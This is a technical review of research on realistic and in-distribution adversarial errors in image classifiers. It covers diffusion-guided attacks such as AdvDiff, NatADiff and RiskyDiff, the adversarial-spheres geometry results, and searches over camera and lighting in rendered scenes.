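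With these settings, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of the ImageNet images. Dai and colleagues collected human judgements only for handwritten digits. Twenty people looked for digits that had turned into the wrong class. They flagged 102 of 1,000 digits from AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 from the GAN attack by Song and colleagues.

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had already attacked classifiers during diffusion sampling. It takes its gradient from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard perturbation attack, which repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the classifier's error and clips the total change to a permitted size. Dai and colleagues object that these steps don't follow from the diffusion model's probabilities and so damage the picture. In their comparison, which used their own re-implementation of AdvDiffuser, the Inception Score fell by 46% with AdvDiffuser and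 by 10% with AdvDiff. They concede that this score is a poor measure for adversarial images because it relies on another classifier, which the attack may also fool.

### When the error is a hidden perturbation

The derivation of AdvDiff assumes that $f$ gives meaningful confidences for half-finished, noisy images. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs, and its output on noise is close to meaningless. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) showed this on an artificial dataset of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. Its ordinary classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images but only 27% of noisy ones, about as good as guessing. When this classifier was used for class guidance, its gradients at successive steps were nearly perpendicular, as random directions would be, and it recognised the requested ball in only 16% of the finished images. A classifier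 trained on noisy images reached 97%. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found the same instability on photographs of faces.

Adversarial guidance therefore helps little in the early steps, as Dai and colleagues also observed. For comparison, Collins and colleagues ran plain adversarial guidance only in the last fifth of the process, when the layout and main object are settled and mostly fine detail can still change.

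Perturbation attacks show that changes to fine detail are enough to fool an ordinary classifier, and Collins and colleagues suggest that guidance tends to settle on a change too small to see. The diffusion model keeps the picture close to realistic images, while the classifier's gradient leads to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, which is usually imperceptibly close. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) gives some support for this. When its experiments used classifier gradients to push existing images towards a class, an ordinary classifier left more adversarial noise in them than one trained to resist perturbations.

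Collins and colleagues generated an image twice from the same random noise, once with adversarial guidance and once without. The two images were nearly identical, but the classifier got only the unguided one right. This is the most direct evidence that the error comes from a pattern the guidance adds, not from what the picture shows. The scene may be far from every training image, but the classifier handles it correctly without that pattern. The guided image is essentially a perturbation-based adversarial example, except that the starting image is generated.

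The measurements by Dai and colleagues fit this account. Their images scored 0.03 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference on which zero means identical, and 0.96 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which one means identical. They don't state which images they compared these with, but the unguided versions are the obvious candidates. They also write that AdvDiff makes its examples with "imperceptible perturbations", which they count as a strength. *AdvDiffuser* likewise reports a perceptual change six times smaller than that of an earlier attack. A small change helps an attacker escape notice, but it is a bad sign for a tester looking for scenes that the classifier can't handle.

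Collins and colleagues also tested the effect over a whole set of images. They averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, which disrupts fine pixel patterns but leaves the content recognisable. On images made by plain guidance towards a random wrong class, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 99.6% to 35.2%. This is close to the error rates of ResNet-152 (32%) and Inception-v3 (35%), which were not used to make the images. When the wrong class was similar to the true one, ResNet-50's error rate fell only to 65.8%, so some of those errors may involve visible content.

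Anyone who uses guidance can check for this problem by regenerating each picture from the same noise with $s = 0$. If the classifier gets the new picture right and people can't see a difference between the two, the error came from a hidden perturbation.

### Guiding towards two classes at once

NatADiff tries to force the guidance to change what the picture shows. Its first change is to stop giving the classifier noisy images. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives an estimate of the finished image at any step:

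$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta(t)\,\hat\epsilon(x_t, y)}{\alpha(t)}.$$

The estimate is cruder than a picture made step by step, but much closer to the kind of image the classifier was built for. In the experiment with sports balls, the same change raised the ordinary classifier's success from 16% to 39%, and also smoothing the gradient over successive steps raised it to 86%. NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on compressed codes, so it must also decode the estimate into pixels and run the gradient back through the decoder.

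Next, the program makes several transformed copies of the estimate, $T_1(\hat x_0), \dots, T_n(\hat x_0)$, and averages the classifier's raw scores $h$ over them before taking the gradient:

$$g = \nabla_{x_t} \log \sigma_{\tilde y}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(T_i(\hat x_0))\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde y}$ converts the scores into a confidence in $\tilde y$. A pixel pattern that fools the classifier on one copy tends to fail on the others, so its influence mostly averages out. Visible features of the wrong class survive the transforms. The program then rescales $g$ to length one, so that $s$ alone sets the size of the push.

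These two changes were not enough. Collins and colleagues found that the pictures still didn't move towards natural errors, perhaps because many starting points had no such error nearby and the guidance pushed them away from realistic images instead. They therefore added boundary guidance, which uses the diffusion model's own knowledge of both classes. Along with the prompt for the true class, the model receives a joint prompt such as "banana and burger". If $v_{\text{both}}$ is the direction from the joint prompt, calculated in the same way as $v_y$, the full formula is

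$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\left[\hat\epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}}\right] + s\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength of the joint prompt, and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, balances the two prompts. Collins and colleagues used $\omega = \rho = 7.5$ and $\mu = 0.2$, which gives the true class a weight of 6 and the joint prompt a weight of 1.5.

These pushes can spoil the picture, so NatADiff also uses time-travel sampling. After a denoising step, the program adds noise to return to the previous level and does the step again. It repeats each step five times between noise levels 800 and 500, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. This gives the diffusion model several chances to repair the damage while the main content is still taking shape. The classifier's push starts at level 700, much earlier than in the plain guidance that Collins and colleagues ran.

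If the classifier doesn't label the finished image $\tilde y$, the program generates another with a larger $s$, for up to five attempts. Against ResNet-50 with random targets, $s$ starts at 50 and rises by 15 each time. An image takes about 103 seconds on average, compared with 13.5 for plain guidance.

### Transfer to other classifiers

A hidden pattern usually works best on the network it was made for, whereas an image that is hard to classify should be hard for other networks too. Collins and colleagues therefore made images against one surrogate classifier and tested them on eight others. In "targeted" attacks, they aimed for a wrong class picked at random. In "untargeted" attacks, they also aimed for one particular class, but an easier one: the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one according to CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable codes.

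Error rates for images made against ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, predictions averaged over transforms | Mean of eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 14.5 | 7 |
| Plain guidance, random class | 99.6 | 35.2 | 31 |
| Plain guidance, similar class | 99.9 | 65.8 | 39 |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9 | 85.7 | 52 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3 | 96.6 | 64 |

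All the methods succeed more than 96% of the time against ResNet-50 itself, so those rates are useless for comparing them. On the eight other classifiers, untargeted NatADiff succeeds 64% of the time, far more than the 39% for untargeted plain guidance. Both used Stable Diffusion and chose the wrong class by similarity, so something else in NatADiff produces images that are harder for classifiers in general.

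The gap between plain guidance and PGD is harder to interpret. PGD starts from real photographs, and the eight classifiers got 6% of those wrong before any attack, so PGD added almost nothing. Guided images come from Stable Diffusion, and Collins and colleagues give no error rate for its unguided output. One of their smaller tests suggests that this rate is high. At the weakest setting, $s = 20$, with ViT-H as the surrogate, ViT-H itself got only 30% of the images wrong, so the guidance had little effect, yet the average error rate over all nine classifiers was 29%. The test had only 50 images and included boundary guidance, but errors spread so evenly across classifiers probably come from the generator or from class names that it misinterprets. Plain guidance with random classes reached 31% on the other classifiers, so its apparent transfer may be mostly due to these errors.

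The joint prompt accounts for only part of NatADiff's advantage. With random classes, the mean error rate on the eight other classifiers was 47% without the joint prompt ($\mu = 0$) and 52% at the chosen $\mu = 0.2$. Turning off the image transforms but keeping the joint prompt lowered the rate to 42%. Plain guidance reached 31%, so much of the increase must come from the transforms, time travel and the earlier start.

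The errors on NatADiff's images also persist under the averaging over transforms, but the method optimises its images for that, so this is weak evidence that they are natural. A fairer test is DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. After DiffPure, ResNet-50 still got 71% of the untargeted NatADiff images wrong, against 42% for plain guidance. DiffPure itself causes some of the remaining errors, since it also raised the mean error rate of the other classifiers on PGD images from 7% to 22%.

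Visibly damaged images can also fool classifiers they weren't made to attack. The highest mean success rate on the other classifiers, 70%, came from targeted attacks that used ViT-H, the largest classifier tested. Collins and colleagues admit that these images contain visible artefacts that "artificially inflate the attack success rate". The images had an Inception Score of 15, compared with 26 to 47 for the other NatADiff runs. ViT-H seems to separate unrelated classes so well that the diffusion model could find few plausible images that ViT-H would get wrong, and produced damaged ones instead.

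### Whether the picture still has one correct label

Collins and colleagues added the joint prompt because many natural errors contain misleading context. In one real photograph, a school bus drives past snowbanks, and ResNet-50 seems to associate vehicles beside snowbanks with snowplows. People would have no doubt about the label, because the photograph shows snow but no snowplow. But the joint prompt names the other object rather than its usual surroundings, so "snowplow and school bus" could produce a bus in the snow, a bus with a plough on the front, or one of each vehicle. In the last case, "snowplow" correctly describes part of the picture, and the organisers of the contest on birds and bicycles would have rejected the image as ambiguous.

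When Collins and colleagues raised $\mu$, some images contained both objects, and in others the wrong class had completely replaced the true one. The mean error rate on the eight other classifiers also rose, reaching 66% at $\mu = 0.5$. A researcher who tuned the method only for transfer would therefore choose a setting that produces more images with two correct labels, or with a different correct label from the one intended.

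At $\mu = 0.2$, Collins and colleagues saw neither problem when they looked through the images. They then showed 60 images to 22 people, who reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Participants couldn't report both classes, so the study can't rule out images that contain two objects. It also covered only 148 classes that are easy to recognise. Untargeted attacks often pair similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and many people couldn't say which of the two a blended image shows. The untargeted images made against ResNet-50 were also no closer to a collection of real misclassified photographs than images from plain guidance were, on an automatic measure of the distance between sets of images.

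### Choosing unusual images before steering

In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods don't keep generated images in the requested class. Their method, RiskyDiff, uses Stable-unCLIP, a diffusion model that takes both a text prompt and a CLIP image embedding. The text names the class, and the embedding roughly determines what sort of picture of that class the model generates.

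The program converts the validation photographs of class $y$ into CLIP codes and computes the mean and variance of each coordinate across the photographs. It then draws new codes from a normal distribution with those means and variances. A small separate network, trained on which validation photographs the classifier got right and wrong, predicts from a code whether the classifier will err. The program keeps drawing codes until this network predicts an error for one.

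Only then does generation start. At each step the program decodes an estimate $\hat x$ of the finished image and computes

$$S = \ell(f(\hat x), y) + \lambda\, h(\hat x)\cdot y_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier has little confidence in $y$. The program doesn't aim at any particular wrong class. The second is the conformity term, in which the product of the image's CLIP code, $h(\hat x)$, and the class name's CLIP code, $y_{\text{text}}$, is large when the two match. The program pushes the image in the direction that increases $S$, with the gradient rescaled to length one. Yu and colleagues set the strength $s$ to 10 for most datasets and $\lambda$ to 0.0001 throughout.

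Four ImageNet classifiers got between 68% and 72% of RiskyDiff's images wrong, with ResNet-50 at 71.5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, error rates were between 78% and 86%. Error rates were lower on two datasets that researchers use to test classifiers in unfamiliar conditions. They were about 40% on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 categories in settings such as autumn or water, and between 19% and 57% on PACS, where the classifiers were trained on paintings.

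Screening is the part of this method most relevant to natural errors, because it uses the classifier's mistakes on real photographs to decide what the new picture should look like. It doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so it cannot hide a pixel pattern in the result. But most of the errors seem to come from the gradient. On NICO++, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 40.2% at the normal strength to 6.9% when Yu and colleagues reduced $s$ to 0.1, well below its 17% error rate on real held-out photographs. The images made at normal strength also fooled three other classifiers only 6% to 13% of the time. This is what one would expect if many of the errors were hidden perturbations. The ImageNet images transferred better, with error rates of 39% to 43% on three other classifiers.

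Yu and colleagues argue that RiskyDiff's images match the requested class better than those of AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser, but they don't count how many do. They show example pictures, including "cats" from the other methods that look more like tigers. They also report that adding RiskyDiff's images to the training data improved accuracy, while adding images from the other methods sometimes reduced it, which they attribute to wrong labels. This is indirect evidence at best, and it doesn't show how many of the 71.5% are real errors.

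When they raised $s$ above 20, many more images no longer showed the class, while the error rate kept climbing, from 58.8% at $s = 20$ to 73.8% at $s = 50$. Raising $\lambda$ lowered the error rate on NICO++, from 41.3% without the conformity term to 40.2% at the chosen setting and 15.9% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether the errors that disappeared were mislabelled images or real mistakes. The conformity term probably removes both, because it favours pictures that CLIP easily matches to the class name. The auxiliary classifier in the GAN attack by Song and colleagues has the same drawback.

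### Why AdvDiff scores 12.5% in one paper and 99% in another

Yu and colleagues also ran AdvDiff's released code against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 misclassified only 12.5% of the resulting images. Dai and colleagues had reported 99.8%, and Collins and colleagues got more than 99% with their own version of the same guidance. The papers don't explain the difference, but their procedures suggest some likely causes.

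Collins and colleagues were much more persistent, raising the strength for each classifier until the attack worked. For plain guidance, they started at $s = 500$ and added 250 after each failure, for up to five attempts. These values aren't on the same scale as AdvDiff's 0.7 because the two programs scale the gradient differently. Collins and colleagues' program also runs the classifier on an estimate of the clean image, while AdvDiff's published algorithm runs it on the noisy one. A success rate above 99% here mainly shows that the attack almost always succeeds when its strength can be raised after each failure.

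That can't explain why Dai and colleagues got 99.8%, since Yu and colleagues used their code and settings. The difference may come from the testing. AdvDiff checks each image inside the attack program and keeps those that fool the classifier. Yu and colleagues saved all the images, then measured the error rate with separate code, as they did for every method. Saving an image rounds its pixel values and may also compress it, and a separate test program may resize it differently or load another version of ResNet-50. Changes like these can stop a hidden pattern from working, but an image with misleading content should still cause an error.

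The transfer results in the same paper support this explanation. AdvDiff's images for ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers 6% to 8% of the time. After saving, the images were therefore only about five percentage points more effective against ResNet-50 than against the other three. If hidden perturbations caused most of the original successes, both the 99.8% and the 12.5% could be accurate measurements of the same method.

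### Deeper and coarser changes

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, note that earlier attacks which optimise a change through the denoising process must store every intermediate state to compute gradients. Memory use therefore grows with the number of steps, and many attacks change only the last tenth or so of the process. IDATA runs two linked copies of the latent code and updates each one using the other, so that it can undo every step exactly. It can then recompute earlier states instead of storing them, so the memory needed for those states stays the same however many steps the attack covers.

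IDATA also splits the latent code into coarse and fine components and alters only the coarse ones, which carry the picture's overall structure. Pan and colleagues expect coarse changes to transfer better because different classifiers depend on the same large structures but respond differently to fine detail. In principle this addresses the hidden-perturbation problem, since an attack that reaches further back and works on coarse structure could change what the picture shows. But IDATA starts from an existing clean photograph, and Pan and colleagues count it as a success when people can't see the change, so even with better transfer its images stay close to the originals.

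## Errors inside a distribution that is known exactly

With artificial data, the experimenter can know the distribution exactly. If a program draws every training example from ranges the experimenter chose, anyone can check whether a new example could have come from that program by comparing its settings with those ranges. The program also determines the true label, so an error inside the ranges must come from the classifier rather than from a faulty generator. Nobody can prove in the same way that a diffusion model's picture belongs to the distribution of ordinary photographs, because nobody can write that distribution down.

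### A classifier for two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a very simple case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each example is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They are spread evenly over each surface, so no part of either sphere is more probable than another. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on, and the point's distance from the centre gives the right answer.

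With $n = 500$, they trained a small neural network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and taking small gradient steps that increased the network's loss. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its label. The search found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

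A simpler network shows how such errors can arise. It computes a weighted sum of squares, $\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2$, where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and classifies the point as outer if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every weight lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Suppose $\alpha_1$ is 1.2 and the other weights are 0.8. A point of the inner sphere that lies on the first axis has a sum of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it as outer. A random point of the inner sphere is spread over all 500 coordinates and has a sum of about 0.8, so the large weight almost never causes an error.

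When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its weights ended up outside the permitted range, yet they estimated its error rate at $10^{-11}$ or less. With unlimited fresh data, every weight ended up within the range. But when they started the network with perfect weights and trained it further, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. This can happen because training reduces the average loss, and a weight outside the range adds almost nothing to it.

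So these errors come from training, not from the task itself. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that solves the task robustly. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart. Linking all points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one group and leaves the outer ones isolated, and a small shift in a test point doesn't change this.

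### Why a rare error can be close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier that makes errors on the sphere, however it was trained. Let $p$ be its accuracy on the inner sphere, with $p \geq 0.5$, and let $d(E)$ be the average distance from a random point of that sphere to the nearest error. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

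where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

A classifier with 99% accuracy on a sphere in 500 dimensions makes errors on 1% of the sphere. By an older theorem in geometry, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when all the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut.

The next step is to find where a cap of that size begins. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$ in size, and over the whole sphere each coordinate closely follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The cap therefore starts at a height of

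$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{500}} \approx \frac{2.33}{22.4} \approx 0.10,$$

and since most points lie near height 0, a typical point is about 0.10 from an error. Two random points are about 1.41 apart. In three dimensions the same calculation gives a very different result, because a cap covering 1% of an ordinary globe starts at a height of 0.98 and most of the globe is far from it.

Better accuracy raises the limit on the distance very slowly. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.21 would require reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000, and at one in 10 million the limit would still be only 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues measured the distance for 60 trained networks of three designs, and all the results were close to the limit.

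The theorem assumes that errors exist and doesn't explain why. It also concerns only the distance from a correctly classified point to an error, not the distance from an error to the training data. In 500 dimensions, nearly every point is far from the training data. Even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a new point would typically be about 1.2 away, so an error 0.18 from that new point would be at least 1.0 from every training point.

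### Noise around a photograph

Ford and colleagues applied a similar argument to real image classifiers by choosing a distribution they could write down. They took one photograph $x_0$ and added independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The distribution of these noisy copies is known, even though the distribution the photograph came from is not.

If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within

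$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

of an error. This holds for every classifier, and the formula is the same one that gives the distance from the clean image to the nearest error for a linear classifier. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the measured distances from noisy images to errors were already close to this limit.

The proof covers the noisy copies but not the clean photograph at their center, so Ford and colleagues relied on measurement for clean photographs. They found the noise level at which a network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. For most test images, the noise level and the distance to that error were related roughly as they would be for a linear classifier. The perturbations that fool these networks are therefore about as small as one would expect from their mistakes on noise.

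Those mistakes are hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

This helps explain perturbation-based adversarial examples, but it explains little about errors on realistic images. A photograph with random noise in every pixel or an adversarial pixel pattern isn't a plausible draw from a collection of clean photographs.

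### Whether photographs are enough like spheres

The sphere theorem depends on the data varying equally in all 500 directions, but photographs and digits vary more in some directions than in others. In MNIST, about 100 directions account for nearly all of the variation among the 784 pixels. An error set can therefore lie at the far end of a direction in which the images are widely spread.

Gilmer and colleagues built a set that contains 1% of the MNIST test digits but is 6.59 units from the average digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 units away on average. Training a network to resist perturbations increased that distance to about 5.0, although its error rate was twice as high, at 1.4%. Because a classifier could make all its errors inside the set Gilmer and colleagues built, no theorem can show that every classifier with 1% error on MNIST must have errors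 close to most digits. The geometry allows classifiers whose errors are much farther away than the ordinary network's.

More recent measurements suggest that the sphere result may be even less relevant to photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions the images of one class occupy. They found about 20 for natural images, both for the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values, and for ImageNet pictures with 150,528. If 20 is the right number to use in the sphere formula, a classifier with 99% accuracy could have errors about 0.5 from a typical point instead of 0.1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained networks in 10 to 90 dimensions, their search found no errors.

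The estimate of 20 isn't decisive. One of the two methods behind it measures how many directions carry most of the variation and gives little weight to directions in which images differ only slightly, though these slight differences can still affect a classifier.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation for perturbation-based errors, based on the region of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sample from this region by changing random noise in gradient steps until the network's confidence is high enough. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions by one measure and at least 500 by another. Such a region extends almost everywhere, so any picture of a dog is close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those more resistant to perturbations had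 regions of lower dimension, though the most resistant still had about 250.

The dimension of 3,060 is probably due in part to the sampling method. The starting noise fills all 3,072 dimensions, and the program stops as soon as it reaches the region. If the region is close to every starting point, the samples will keep most of their starting noise. The high dimension and the short distance to the region would then reflect the same fact, and would be less independent than the paper suggests.

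Nearly all of the samples look like noise to a person, so they are far outside the data distribution. The theory may explain why a small pixel pattern can change a classifier's label from dog to cat, but it doesn't predict how often a classifier fails on an ordinary picture of a dog. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors among images on the data manifold, and say that their theory isn't limited to errors outside it. Finding out whether object classifiers make errors on the manifold requires a direct test.

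### CMA-Search and a task with two boxes

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) ran that test with rendered objects in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*. They first tried their search method on a very easy artificial task.

Each example in this task is a list of $N$ numbers. In the first class, every number is drawn uniformly at random between −10 and 10. In the second, every number is between 20 and 40. A classifier could get every example right by answering "second class" only when the first number is above 15. We can tell whether a point belongs to the distribution by checking that all its numbers lie in the same range.

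The search method, CMA-Search, looks for an error close to a point that the classifier gets right. It uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which needs only the classifier's outputs and no gradients:

1. Place a normal distribution around the starting point, equally wide in every direction.
2. Draw a batch of candidates from it, staying inside the ranges that produced the training data.
3. Run the classifier on each candidate. If it gets one wrong, return that candidate and stop.
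4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the classifier's confidence in the correct class, lowest first.
5. Move the centre of the normal distribution towards the best candidates, and stretch the distribution in the directions that lowered the confidence.
6. Go back to step 2, for up to 1,500 rounds on this task.

The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but when Madan and colleagues searched from 1,000 correctly classified points at a time, they found an in-distribution error from almost every one. They found errors in as few as five dimensions. With enough training data the errors became rare, but the amount needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

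They attribute this growth to a shortage of training points where one class gives way to the other. Errors should occur mainly in these places, and random training points become less likely to fall there as the number of dimensions rises. In the task with boxes, the part of the first class nearest to the second is the corner where all the numbers are close to 10. Few points would count as near the corner even under a very loose test that only requires every number to be positive. In 10 dimensions, one point in 1,024 passes this test, so 50,000 points from the first class would include about 49. In 20 dimensions, about one in a million passes, and 50,000 points would probably include none. The network then has to extrapolate to the corner from more distant points.

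Kindermans and Staats found something similar in their artificial task, where the few errors that remained on the data manifold also tended to lie near the true boundary. The two results differ in how common such errors are, possibly because the tasks and search methods differ. Together, they suggest that restricting inputs to the data distribution removes many errors but not all, and that the number left depends heavily on the task and the amount of data.

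Once there was enough data for some networks to become robust, robustness also depended strongly on the starting weights. Madan and colleagues took a network that had been trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions and resisted the search. They retrained it many times, each time changing one source of randomness, such as the order of the training steps, the sample of training points or the starting weights. Two networks with the same training data and nearly perfect accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily a search finds errors, and test accuracy does not reveal this difference.

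Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors to a training set of 100,000 points and retrained, but the search still found new errors. Thin coverage near the transitions would explain this, because 20 dimensions contain far more uncovered regions than 20,000 extra points can fill.

### Rendered objects

For the main experiment, Madan and colleagues used rendered scenes instead of lists of numbers. They took 40 3D models from each of 11 object categories and rendered each model about 1,000 times, producing roughly half a million images. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up and one for the width of its view. Each scene has one to four lights, and another 11 numbers describe each light's position, direction, size and colour.

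The program sampled all these settings uniformly from fixed ranges. The camera could view an object from any direction and at any tilt, so the training set didn't favour the angles photographers prefer, as web photographs do. Every object had the same plain material and every scene had the same background, so neither could give a network a misleading cue to an object's class.

CMA-Search then started from new images that a network classified correctly and, for up to 15 rounds, changed either the camera or the lights. The table gives the share of starting images for which the search found an error, and the average size of the change as a percentage of the permitted range.

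| Network | Errors found by moving the camera (%) | Average camera change (%) | Errors found by changing the lights (%) | Average lighting change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 | 6.52 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 58 | 1.79 | 36 | 5.36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 45 | 2.32 | 40 | 7.03 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53 | 2.22 | 25 | 6.72 |
| ViT | 85 | 1.34 | 65 | 4.63 |
| DeiT | 85 | 1.27 | 51 | 4.54 |
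| DeiT, distilled | 86 | 1.22 | 55 | 4.49 |

The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to be less sensitive to moving an object sideways in the picture. This helped somewhat, but moving a camera in three dimensions also changes which parts of the object are visible and how large they look. ViT and the two DeiT networks did worst. They are transformers, which usually need more training data than the other designs. Each percentage is based on about 200 starting images, so differences of a few points mean little.

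The networks' errors didn't cluster at particular camera positions or tilts, whereas people recognise objects less easily from unusual angles or upside down. Madan and colleagues regard this as support for their explanation in terms of class transitions. The support is indirect, because nobody can say where in the space of scenes a plane would turn into a car, or therefore whether the errors are near such a place.

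### How much a nearby error shows

These results are strong evidence against two common excuses for a classifier. One is that the failing image comes from outside the training distribution, and here the settings show that it doesn't. The other is that the generator made a mistake, but the same renderer produced the training images, the correctly classified images and the errors. The label is certain too, because the object never changes. (This doesn't guarantee that a person could recognise a plain grey object in dim light from directly below.)

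The networks were not very accurate to begin with, however. ResNet classified only about 75% of ordinary test images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly, ten random new views would include at least one error 94% of the time, so finding errors with CMA-Search is unremarkable. The small size of the changes is more interesting, though it too is less surprising in a network that is so often wrong. The result on the task with boxes is more striking, since the networks there were over 99% accurate.

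The errors are also close to images that the classifier gets right. For an object in the training set, the network has seen about 1,000 views of that object, and the new failure differs from a correctly classified view by a slight movement of the camera. This is a different kind of failure from misclassifying a shark on sand after seeing sharks only in water. A high rate of errors close to correctly classified images doesn't show that errors far from them are common. CMA-Search also stops at the first error, so it can't show whether that error is an isolated point among correct answers or the edge of a large region where the classifier fails.

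Madan and colleagues extended the search to photographs, where moving the camera is harder. They used a model that predicts from one photograph how the scene would look from a slightly different position, and found small changes of viewpoint that made a ResNet18 and CLIP misclassify ImageNet pictures. The published paper also reports such errors on photographs from Co3D, a collection of real objects filmed from many angles. Madan and colleagues discarded the blurry pictures that the view-changing model sometimes produced. They acknowledge that the remaining ImageNet pictures are only approximately in-distribution, so the exact check is no longer available for photographs.

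### Poses that leave the training distribution

An earlier experiment with rendered objects produced errors on images much further from familiar ones, but those images were outside the distribution. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used detailed three-dimensional models of 30 objects in ImageNet classes, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. The models were rendered on a plain background and tested on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the renderings from common viewpoints, compared with 77% of real photographs, so rendering alone didn't cause the errors.

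They then changed only the pose, which is set by six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. When they chose these numbers at random, the classifier was right on a median of 3.09% of poses across objects. In some failures the object is easy to recognise, such as a school bus on its side. Others reveal less about the classifier, because the random poses include objects so far away that they look tiny, or so close that the frame cuts them off.

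Small changes in pose often caused errors. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that the classifier recognised and varied one pose parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8°.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the images that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These high transfer rates are mainly evidence that ImageNet classifiers of that time failed on unusual poses in general, since AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses in a separate test that did not use Inception-v3 to select them. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

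Alcorn and colleagues describe these poses as out-of-distribution because people rarely photograph overturned buses and ImageNet contains few such pictures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the experiment on the border between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data, since the attacker may change the pose without limit. In the experiment by Madan and colleagues, the cameras tilted in every direction, so an upside-down bus would have been an ordinary sample. For a classifier trained on web photographs, it is unusual at best. Overturned buses exist, however, and Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of objects in odd poses that the classifier also got wrong.

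They added misclassified poses to AlexNet's training set to test whether the gap in the training data had caused the errors. The network's error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. So the network had learned what those 30 objects look like from every side, but very little about how a bus or a fire engine looks when turned over.

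## Searching over descriptions of scenes

Madan and colleagues described each scene by numbers for the camera and the lights, so their search could vary only what a rendering program can set. A sentence such as "a school bus in heavy fog at dusk" can describe much more, which is why several methods search over sentences. These methods turn each sentence into a picture with a text-to-image model, or apply it to an existing photograph with an image editor, and look for sentences whose pictures the classifier gets wrong.

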